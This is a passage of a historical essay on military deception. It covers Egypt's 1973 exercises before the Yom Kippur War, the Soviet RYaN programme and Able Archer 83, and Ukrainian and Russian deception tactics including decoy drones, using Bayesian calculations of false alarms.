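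In both versions, no war followed, which made Zeira look right. Gawrych thinks this experience explains why senior commanders hardly questioned Zeira's estimates in the autumn. If he is correct, the commanders learned in the spring to trust Zeira's judgment more than they learned to ignore troops at the canal.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Bayes' rule shows how repeated exercises can make a warning sign useless. Suppose that in any given period an attack has a prior probability of 1 percent. Large forces gather at the canal before 90 percent of real attacks, and in 5 percent of the periods when no attack is coming. Then:

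P(attack given the sign) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

If an alert causes one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent in an attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 5 percent. The defender therefore mobilizes when a sign raises that chance from 1 percent to 15 percent.

Now the other side starts holding exercises, so that forces gather in 50 percent of the periods without an attack:

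P(attack given the sign) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.009 / 0.504 ≈ 0.018

The sign still appears before 90 percent of attacks, but the chance of an attack when it appears is now under 2 percent, so a rational defender stops reacting to it. The defender would stop reacting once the false-alarm rate passed about 17 percent, so the controller did not have to raise the rate to 50 percent.

| Rate of the sign when no attack is coming | Chance of attack once the sign appears | False alarms for each real one |
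|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 15 percent | 5.5 |
| 17 percent | 5 percent | 19 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 percent | 55 |

The defender in the bottom row acts correctly by his own standards. He avoids 55 useless mobilizations for every useful one he forgoes, but he is unprepared for every attack. Egypt had a further advantage because its front-line units consisted mainly of regular soldiers, who were already on duty, while Israel could respond fully to an exercise only by calling reservists away from their jobs.

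These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the sign as either present or absent, whereas real deployments vary in size. The Agranat Commission found the October deployment "without precedent in the size of the forces", which should have made it more alarming than the usual autumn exercise.

### The exercise that was not an exercise

On 22 September Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, ordered their commanders to attack on 6 October. Egypt had already announced its autumn exercise, scheduled for 1 to 7 October. On 27 September Cairo Radio announced a mobilization of reservists. Units marched to the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind the sand embankment. Convoys brought bridging equipment to the canal and left some of it hidden there in the same way.

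An exercise is unusually good cover because it involves most of the same actions as preparing an attack. Egypt could leave 100,000 men in plain view as long as it gave a harmless reason for their presence, which it then worked to make more believable. On 4 October, according to Gawrych, the government announced that it was demobilizing 20,000 troops and made a show of granting soldiers leave for the pilgrimage to Mecca. On the morning of the attack, soldiers posed as fishermen along the canal.

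Most of the Egyptian army also believed it was on exercise. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports, from declassified testimony to the commission, that only 18 of 281 captured Egyptian officers had known of the attack two days before it began. Platoon commanders learned of it six hours before. The secrecy also made the deception more convincing, because officers who think they are on exercise talk that way on the radio.

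Other stories directly supported the conception, giving Israeli analysts new reasons for a conclusion they had already reached. Egyptian officials planted reports in Arab newspapers that the army was having serious trouble with its Soviet equipment. They also spread rumors that Sadat was ill and had people look for a house in Europe where he could supposedly be treated.

### Israel's last eleven days of peace

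On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Asked whether Egypt would join them, he said he thought the two countries would cooperate. Brookings reports that Zeira and his deputy dismissed the warning as vague. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk and had listened to the meeting, took the warning to mean war with both Egypt and Syria, but his superior called him an alarmist.

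By 30 September nearly the whole Syrian army stood ready for an offensive. Israeli officers also took this as a sign that Syria would retaliate on a small scale, because Israeli pilots had shot down twelve Syrian fighters in an air battle on 13 September. Gawrych describes the battle as an unexpected incident during a routine reconnaissance flight, so part of what misled Israel was an accident.

Two days before the war, aerial photographs of the Egyptian side of the canal showed 1,350 tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces. The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse* contrasts these with the 450 Israeli soldiers in the forts along the canal and the 290 tanks behind them. Late that evening, Israeli intelligence learned that Soviet aircraft were flying to Egypt and Syria to collect the families of Soviet officials. Sadat and Assad had told Moscow about the coming war, and Moscow had asked to evacuate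 its people.

A military exercise would not explain why Soviet families were evacuated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Soviet families leave suddenly before half of all real attacks and in only 1 percent of other periods, whether or not an exercise is under way. The evacuation then multiplies the odds of attack by 50. Even a defender whose estimate has fallen to 1.8 percent after repeated exercises should now put the chance of war at about 48 percent, far above the level at which an alert is worthwhile. The false-alarm calculation can therefore excuse Israel for ignoring troop movements, but not for its decisions of 5 October.

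Elazar met his commanders that morning, and none of them could explain the evacuation. He canceled leave, put the regular army on its highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front. He did not call up the reserves, because he still expected intelligence to give him another day or two of notice. The commission held that he should have recommended a large mobilization that morning, even without knowing the enemy's intentions. Another warning arrived that afternoon, 22 hours before the war. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded* describes it as a warning "of a very rare kind" and blames its neglect on an "entrenched conception".

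Definite word of the attack came at about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October, and Zeira now reported that it would begin at 18:00. Meir met her advisers at 8:05, and the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that they disagreed about how many reservists to call up. Elazar wanted four armored divisions and at least 100,000 people, while the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, thought two divisions and 70,000 people would be enough. Meir sided with Elazar but refused his request for a preemptive air strike, which he wanted partly because so little warning remained. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* attributes her refusal to concern about diplomatic risk, and adds that Elazar and Dayan had both underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to hold until the reservists arrived. The attack began about four hours earlier than Zeira had predicted,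 during the first stages of the mobilization.

### Conditioning or self-deception

Egypt certainly planned the autumn deception. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, dates the start of the plan to 26 October 1972, two days after the meeting at which Sadat fell out with Sadiq. It is less clear whether Egypt held the earlier exercises to dull Israeli warning, since an army that plans to cross a canal under fire has to practice the crossing. The repeated alarms may have been a by-product of this training that the planners recognized as useful and then exploited.

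Gawrych notes that Egyptian accounts tend to describe meticulous planning, and he attributes much of the surprise to Israeli overconfidence. Both sides have a motive to exaggerate the role of deception. Egyptian officers get credit for designing it, and the Israeli officers who missed the attack can say they were outwitted, which is less embarrassing than having ignored the evidence.

The outcome alone doesn't show whether the exercises dulled Israel's warning, because a stubborn belief can produce the same estimate as a long series of false alarms. A defender who is convinced that the enemy lacks the necessary weapons might start from a prior of 0.1 percent. With the original false-alarm rate of 5 percent, before any exercises, troops gathering at the canal would raise his estimate to 1.8 percent, the same figure that the exercises produced.

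American intelligence made the same mistake, even though the United States had no reservists to call up each time Egypt held an exercise. On 5 October an American assessment found that the Egyptian exercises did "not appear to be preparations for an offensive", according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA declassified intel files reveal briefings on Israel* (2016). The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* explains that its analysts thought Arab military weakness made an attack unlikely, and did not explore whether leaders might start a war for political ends even if they could lose it. This suggests that misjudging Egypt's motives was enough to cause the error, even without costly false alarms. The comparison is weak, however, because the CIA relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war.

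The conception would be a product of steering if Egypt had planted it, as some people believe. Most Egyptians, according to Brookings, think Marwan was a double agent and a national hero. Most experts who have studied the evidence disagree. Marwan had given Israel Egypt's actual war plans, and Israel's final warning came from him. That warning gave the wrong hour for the attack, but this may not have been a lie. Egypt had wanted to attack at 18:00, but its war minister agreed to 14:05 during a visit to Damascus on 3 October. Marwan spent that day in Libya, arranging to move Egyptian aircraft out of danger, and may not have heard of the change.

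Egypt seems to have added a well-planned cover story to a belief that Israel had largely formed on its own. The exercises offered an easy explanation for the troop movements, and the conception led Israeli intelligence to accept it. But on 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs in military intelligence considered war certain or highly likely, and the estimate that reached the government did not reflect their view. The weak point in Israel's assessment process was therefore a few people at the top, and no other body was responsible for assessing the same reports.

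### Steering without computers

Egypt did all this with soldiers, trucks and newspapers. It needed time, and it had six years between the wars, with a definite plan in the last year. It also needed to show Israel things it could not miss, such as the Egyptian soldiers whom Israeli lookouts could watch swimming and fishing across the canal.

Finally, Egypt had to see how Israel responded, and it was partly guessing. Israeli leaders explained their thinking in press interviews, especially before the election due that October, and Sadat had his staff study what they said. A large call-up of civilians is also hard to hide, so Egypt could tell that Israel was not mobilizing, but it did not know why. Marwan's last report, in the Israel State Archives, describes the Egyptians as surprised by the lack of reaction. They thought the Israelis might have failed to grasp what was happening, or might be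 watching calmly, ready to destroy the Egyptian army as soon as it moved. The report does not name the people who thought this, and they may not have belonged to the small group that ran the deception. But planners who were sure they had lulled Israel would not have been surprised. Egypt attacked without finding out, using a plan that allowed for an Israeli tank counterattack within half an hour.

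## The Soviet war scare of 1983 and the KGB's computer model

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared dismissing the signs of an attack, as Israeli intelligence had in 1973. The German invasion of 1941 had caught their country unprepared, and their senior commanders had lived through it. In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB (the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service), told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. He made warning of such a strike the KGB's highest priority. This became known as Operation RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

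The most detailed public account of the operation and its computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990). The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials, but no Soviet ones. It concluded that the Soviet fear had been real and that American intelligence had underestimated it. The National Security Archive (2015), a private research institute, published the report after a 12-year effort to get it declassified.

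### What officers had to look for

Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to draw up the first list of things to report. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it, and some officers abroad thought the resulting requirements were badly conceived. In February 1983 the KGB sent a permanent assignment to its stations in London and other NATO capitals. Moscow assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so officers had about a week to notice the preparations. They had to report every two weeks, even if they found nothing new.

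A government that expects a nuclear war has to protect its leaders, treat the wounded and save what it values, so the KGB asked for far more than military intelligence. According to the board, officers were to track the movement of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewelry and rare paintings. In London they also had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), also lists unusually full parking lots at government buildings, officials all leaving a dinner at once, blood drives, and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

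Some of these signs are more useful as warnings than others. A mass slaughter of livestock is rare enough to be informative, though it could also mean an outbreak of disease. A full parking lot is less informative because it may have an ordinary cause, such as a budget deadline.

### The scale and its danger line

The computer model was older than the search for signs and had a different purpose. It measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The board reports that the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into operation in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model.

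The model used a database of 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo a single rating of Soviet power each month, on a scale that fixed American power at 100.

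| Soviet rating (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior |

If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to the next sentence of the declassified report, the Soviet Union would then launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks. Censors removed the beginning of that sentence, which may have qualified the claim or attributed it to a single informant. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to any military plan, or that the Politburo had prepared for a reading below 40.

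A rating of this kind is a ratio of Soviet to American power, so it can fall even if Soviet power stays the same. It drops from 45 to 40 if Soviet power shrinks by 11 percent or if American power grows by 12.5 percent. Because the model counted economic strength, a long American boom could have moved the rating toward the danger line even if no one in Washington was planning a war.

KGB analysts treated a low rating as dangerous because they assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The assumption was a premise of the model, so no result could be evidence against it. It was also doubtful, since the United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

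The model's pessimism about Soviet strength was better founded. American simulations built to approximate the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They may also have been more willing to accept the model's assumption about American intentions because it was roughly right about Soviet weakness.

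### How the KGB collected its own alarm

The stations abroad introduced a separate error. Much of what the board knew about them came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and defected in 1985. None of the London officers who reported on political matters for RYaN believed an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken and that the station might be partly to blame because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

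The KGB's London station kept sending reports. Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives, so the station reported a story about a local campaign for blood donors. In March 1984 headquarters praised the station's work and called the blood-donor report especially interesting, which showed the officers what to look for next. That month the station also reported a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", although it had taken the story from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles.

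KGB reports customarily left out their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell whether a report came from a newspaper or from an agent inside NATO. They also could not tell when the sender thought a report was meaningless. The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and those reports worried them more.

Bayes' rule shows how large the error can become. Suppose headquarters initially puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and believes that each alarming report is twice as likely to arrive if an attack is coming. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the estimate to about 51 percent. But if the officers had orders to find something and would have sent the same ten reports whether or not an attack was coming, the estimate should remain at 1 in 1,000.

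Headquarters in Moscow gave its reports too much weight because it failed to see that its own demands were producing them, whereas Israeli analysts in 1973 had discounted troop movements too heavily. The two-week reporting rule could have helped, since a reply that nothing unusual had happened is evidence against an attack. But the London station often missed the deadline, and officers who found something got the praise.

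It is less clear that these reports moved the model's rating. The board writes that trivial items entered the database but does not give their weights, and a blood drive could hardly have changed a measure of national power built from 40,000 elements. More likely, the reports alarmed their readers, and the falling rating made the reports easier to believe.

### Able Archer 83

By the autumn of 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst in about twenty years. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada. American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in West Germany at the end of the year, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. But they overestimated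 the missile's range, which Warsaw Pact sources put at 2,500 kilometers. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases.

Able Archer was NATO's annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, a command post exercise in which headquarters exchange messages about largely imaginary forces. In the 1983 scenario, as Miles summarizes it, Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they entered West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, which failed to stop the advance. According to Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), the imaginary commanders received approval for further nuclear strikes on the afternoon of 10 November and carried them out the next morning, when the exercise ended.

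Sources disagree about when Able Archer 83 began. A British intelligence report of March 1984 and the historian Gordon Barrass dated the exercise from 2 to 11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) disputes these dates, citing a US Air Force report written after the exercise. The Advisory Board and Miles give 7 to 11 November.

NATO held the exercise every year, but the National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four new elements in this one. NATO had changed its procedures and message formats for the transition to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started on general alert, but this time they moved up to it through each stage from normal readiness. The board also heard that some American aircraft practiced taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. A Soviet officer looking for war preparations could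 therefore have seen something close to the sequence he had been told to expect.

The Soviet military responded on a scale the board considered unprecedented for this exercise. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and air units suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Some forces went to 30-minute readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November Moscow sent a telegram ordering KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a heightened alert at American bases and to check for signs of a coming nuclear attack.

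When Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert level, he recommended that American forces not raise theirs. The board calls this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Moscow might fear an attack. In a memorandum of January 1989, which the National Security Archive (2025) has republished, Perroots wrote that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He asked what might have happened if the United States had begun precautionary preparations of its own. Soviet intelligence would then have had a real American mobilization to report, where before there had been only an imaginary one.

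### Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack

In March 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only making propaganda. The National Security Archive's answer is "both", but American intelligence at the time mostly judged the fear to be propaganda. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, found that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Two national estimates in 1984 agreed. Some officials suspected that the Soviets wanted their secret orders to leak, to frighten the West out of deploying its missiles. That would have made the war scare an attempt at reflexive control. A national estimate of July 1985 rejected the idea, because Moscow could not have controlled when the orders leaked or what the West would learn from them.

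The board based its case for real Soviet fear on the economic cost and secrecy of Soviet preparations. In 1984 the Politburo kept army trucks and soldiers away from the harvest for the first time since 1968, and Soviet factories switched from making tractors to making tanks. A government is unlikely to give up harvest labor and tractors for a bluff. Many of the steps taken around Able Archer were also secret, which makes little sense if their purpose was to impress Washington. Warsaw Pact exercises had also always portrayed a NATO surprise attack as growing out of a large training maneuver, so Soviet officers had trained to suspect an exercise like Able Archer.

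The board was more cautious about the exercise. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The often-quoted line that the United States may have placed relations "on a hair trigger" refers to 1983 as a whole.

Miles argues from Eastern European archives and interviews with former Soviet officials that no Soviet leader expected an attack in November 1983. East German intelligence knew the exercise's scenario in advance and had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored the circuits NATO would use to order the release of nuclear weapons and believed they would recognize a real order. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting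 after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came up there.

Miles also doubts that RYaN could have caused a crisis. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project had not yet been taken. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and the Warsaw Pact services settled their final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. This is hard to reconcile with a model whose results had gone to the Politburo every month since 1979. One account may describe an existing program that compared national power, and the other a planned system for analyzing signs of attack. Even the board dates the rating of 45 to 1984, and it gives no figure for November 1983.

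Some of Miles's other evidence is weaker. He notes that no copy of the November telegram has turned up and that KGB officers in Washington did not remember it. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and the board describes a telegram to Western Europe, which officers in Washington might never have seen. Miles also says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened commanders would have kept it in place. According to the board, however, flights were suspended until 10 November and the alert was lifted by the 11th, which would overlap with the nuclear phase.

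The two sides rely on conflicting recollections from Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. Miles cites a 1989 interview with McFarlane for the claim that the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to reassure Moscow. But McFarlane told the board that he could not remember hearing about Able Archer while he was in office.

Documents that the National Security Archive posted in November 2025 strengthen the evidence that the Soviet military was worried, but not that the Politburo panicked. In a confidential article from February 1984, the Soviet colonel L. V. Levadov wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. Levadov was writing for other officers and had good reason to urge vigilance, but he was not trying to influence Western voters. A CIA paper first published in the same collection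 leaves open how far the war scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war". The Archive also reports that the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history of the period.

Soviet leaders probably feared that the United States was acquiring the ability to strike first, and some of their air forces took serious precautions during the exercise. However, the evidence that the leaders expected an attack that week is poor. In July 1981, a few months after his warning to the KGB, Andropov told the East German security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He expected them to seek superiority and use it to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting.

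### Who could have steered it

There is no evidence that anyone in the West tried to manipulate RYaN. The KGB's error came from its own assumptions and incentives, so a target can make the mistake a controller might want even when no controller is involved.

A controller could still have exploited the system. Gordievsky gave Britain the KGB's instructions, which described much of the Soviet filter. A Western government could have raised the alarm by organizing a few blood drives and keeping the lights on in its ministries, or lowered it before a real attack by postponing blood drives and leaving the paintings on the walls. The power rating would have been harder to change because many of its figures came from the Soviet planning authorities, but false news of an American weapons breakthrough might have lowered it.

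American agencies may have fed the system by accident. The FBI told the board that in some double-agent operations, the agencies had passed the Soviets material on military programs that "could be interpreted to imply" an intention to attack first. Such operations aim to make the other side trust the agent, so the material would have reached Moscow from a source it believed.

A controller who could manipulate the model's output still could not have controlled the Soviet decision. The board found no plan linking the rating to a specific response, so a controller who pushed it below 40 could not have known whether the Politburo would spend more on weapons, offer concessions or prepare to strike. Soviet military doctrine favored striking first once a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent, so a false alarm meant to waste Soviet money could have led to a war.

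Knowing what an opponent watches can also help reassure him. According to the National Security Archive, a March 1984 CIA memorandum indicates that some American officials already thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the secretary of defense, cautioned that another exercise, Night Train 84, could be perceived "as showing an intent for use of nuclear weapons".

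## Radio tricks, decoys and machine classifiers in Ukraine

On the front line in Ukraine, a side that sends a false signal can sometimes watch the reaction within minutes, whereas Western governments took months to work out how Moscow had read Able Archer. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a case from the night of 5 January 2025. Édouard Maurin, a French writer, was serving near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine with a volunteer platoon that was due to occupy a trench at the village of Kotlyne the next day. Staff at the command post did not know which side held the trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin therefore radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench.

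Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed. They began to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position, apparently with a prisoner, to see who was there.

The call gave the Russians a reason to leave cover, and when they did, the Ukrainians learned that Russians held the trench. One stimulus can therefore both steer a target and reveal information about it. It reveals information only if the target's reaction depends on the fact the sender wants to know. Suppose the command post saw a 50 percent chance that the Russians held the trench. Suppose also that the chance of men coming out to search soon after the call was 60 percent if the Russians held it and 5 percent if they did not. Seeing the search then raises the estimate that the Russians hold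 the trench from 50 to 92 percent. Seeing no search lowers it only to 30 percent, because Russians holding the trench might well have stayed in the bunker.

In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (2026), Maurin reports that the first eight men of his platoon to enter the trench were out of combat within 24 hours, and the next four within ten minutes.

The story depends on Maurin's account, and the men could have come out for some other reason, though the timing makes that unlikely. Soldiers who search a trench and find no one learn that the call was fake, and next time they may stay inside or stage a reaction of their own. Maurin writes that his unit later used the same method to pretend it held ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere. In that case, the main purpose was to steer the Russians, and measuring them was secondary.

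### The offensive that Ukraine announced

In the summer of 2022 Ukrainian leaders spoke openly of retaking the southern region of Kherson, and Russia moved troops there from the Kharkiv region in the northeast. On 5 September Ukraine attacked near Kharkiv. *Ukrainian Kharkiv Counter Offensive and Information Operations*, on the Australian Army website The Cove, estimates that Ukraine had retaken 3,000 square kilometers by 10 September. According to Warrior Maven, a military news site, the roughly 20,000 Russian troops in the headquarters town of Izyum appeared to have left to avoid encirclement.

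Some Ukrainians immediately said they had planned it this way. In a newspaper report reposted by the blog War News Updates (2022), Taras Berezovets, a press officer for a special forces brigade, called the southern campaign "a big special disinformation operation". The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Ukraine Project* that Ukrainian leaders had discussed their strikes in the south much more ostentatiously than those near Kharkiv and had confused the Russians about their intentions. The Modern War Institute's *The Kherson Ruse* adds that Ukraine led the Kharkiv attack with only a few tanks to make it look like the feint.

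The evidence for opportunism is that the southern offensive was real. The editor of War News Updates objected that it had killed and wounded thousands of Ukrainian soldiers for minimal gains, which are very heavy losses for a feint. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 1* also reported that Ukrainian troops were still attacking there weeks after the breakthrough. If the southern offensive had been only a diversion, Ukraine would have had little reason to continue it once it had worked.

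Several of the facts fit both explanations. The Modern War Institute lists good reasons for the Russians to expect an attack on Kherson: it was farther from their supply lines, it already had a resistance movement, and Ukraine needed its farmland and access to the Black Sea. These were equally good reasons for Ukraine to attack it. The small number of tanks near Kharkiv may have been a disguise, or Ukraine may have expected modest gains there and then exploited an unexpected gap.

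Berezovets was speaking during a victory, when armies tend to claim that they planned their success. A Ukrainian order from before the public talk about Kherson that named Kharkiv as the main objective would be much better evidence. Without one, the most plausible reading is that Ukraine prepared two real attacks, advertised one of them, and then put its effort where the Russians had become weak. As with Kongming's campfires, the signal about Kherson could be truthful and still draw the Russians to the wrong place.

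### The response Russia expected in 2022

Russia had tried to steer Ukraine on a larger scale before it invaded on 24 February 2022. Jelmar de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer, sorts Russia's efforts by purpose in an article based on his bachelor's thesis. Russia first tried to turn Ukrainians against their government and to keep their army focused on the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed separatists had fought since 2014. Once the invasion began, it tried to disrupt the army's communications and persuade Ukrainians to stop fighting.

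The effort to draw attention to the Donbas looks the most successful. Russia called its troop build-ups in April and November 2021 exercises. It said the troops would go home but left artillery and armored vehicles behind. In early 2022 it sent loaded amphibious warships from the Baltic to the Black Sea, through the English Channel and the Strait of Gibraltar. Some experts thought it would have made more military sense to move the troops overland to Crimea and load them there, out of sight. De Kievit believes Russia wanted NATO countries to see the ships and warn Kyiv, which would then expect a limited attack in the southeast. When Russia invaded, Ukraine's best units were near the Donbas, and Russian troops near Kyiv outnumbered the defenders twelve to one.

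Russia may have caused little of this. War had been going on in the Donbas for eight years, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to keep its best units there anyway. The distraction was also not enough to let Russia take Kyiv.

Western governments were an audience as well as a channel. Between 18 and 22 February, the separatists spread footage of supposed Ukrainian attacks on Russian speakers, meant to make an invasion look like peacekeeping. By 23 February, the investigative group Bellingcat had published an article debunking material of this kind, as de Kievit's references show.

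Russia's main failure was its attempt to influence the people of Ukraine. Russian state media spent 2021 calling President Volodymyr Zelensky a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet. In the first days of the war, Vladimir Putin appealed to the Ukrainian army in a video, Russian generals contacted Ukrainian generals directly, and automated accounts sent text messages to lower-ranking officers. The messages urged them to overthrow the government or at least not to resist. Russia seems to have expected this to work. It sent riot police with its front-line units to control crowds in a captured Kyiv, and within a week poor logistics had left a long column near the city in trouble.

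Russia did not get the response it expected because its model of the opponent was wrong. In the terms of Novikov and his colleagues, it was trying to steer a phantom, an opponent that existed only in its model. Its messages gave people who hated their government a reason to abandon it, but most recipients did not hate it. In Kherson and Mykolaiv, in the largely Russian-speaking south, residents dug trenches and reported Russian movements. The Ukrainian army had so many volunteers that it turned some away for lack of weapons.

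De Kievit suggests that the nearly bloodless seizure of Crimea in 2014 may have made Russia too confident in these methods and Ukrainians more alert to them. That fits the calculation for a target who suspects its opponent of bluffing, where each trick it discovers makes the next one less likely to work.

One of the attempts used AI. In March 2022, hackers used a Ukrainian television station's website to post a deepfake, a computer-generated video, of Zelensky surrendering. The fake was poor, and Zelensky answered it almost immediately with a video of his own. A better fake might have convinced more people, but only for a while, because Zelensky was still in office and able to reply.

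De Kievit counts some actions as reflexive control that have little to do with an opponent's reasoning, such as the hacking of Viasat, a satellite network the Ukrainian army used, in the opening minutes of the invasion. He adds a category called "disruption" to Komov's list for such cases, citing Leonenko's view of computers as targets. But losing a satellite link does not give an army grounds for any decision. A better example of his is the decoys Russia flew over Ukraine in the first days of the war. Air defense units that switched on their equipment to engage them revealed their positions to Russian aircraft.

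### Decoy drones

Russia now uses decoys on a much larger scale. Its main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies into its target and explodes. Russia builds its own version, the Geran, at the Alabuga factory complex. Since 2024 it has launched cheaper decoy drones alongside both, mostly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya.

Foam and wood reflect radar weakly, so the decoys carry a Luneburg lens. This is a ball of material that bends radio waves more strongly toward its center. A radar wave that enters on one side comes to a focus on the far side, where a metal coating reflects it back toward the radar. A small ball can therefore return the echo of a much larger object. In the ideal case its radar cross section, the measure of how large an object appears to radar, is:

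radar cross section = 4π³ × (radius)⁴ / (wavelength)²

A lens 10 centimeters across, seen by a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimeters, has a cross section of about 0.9 square meters, more than a hundred times the area of its outline. Doubling the diameter multiplies the cross section by 16. The radar operator sees a slow object at the right height with an echo of about the right strength. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with decoy drones* in 2024, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat described a simple version made from a 3D-printed ball wrapped in foil.

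At that time the Ukrainian military said decoys made up as many as half of all Russian drones. Ihnat gave the same share in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). By October 2025 his figure was 40 percent (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles the official figures for 2025. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* provide counts for 2026.

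| Month | Drones launched | Share of decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42 percent | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40 percent | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | about 37 percent | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34 percent | Institute for Science and International Security |

The monthly averages don't show how the share of armed drones varies by type of attack. On the night of 5 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were armed and the rest were decoys. In small attacks on particular targets, up to 80 percent can be armed. Anokhin explains that the largest attacks usually accompany missiles, and that the drones serve mainly to exhaust the air defenses so that more of the expensive missiles get through.

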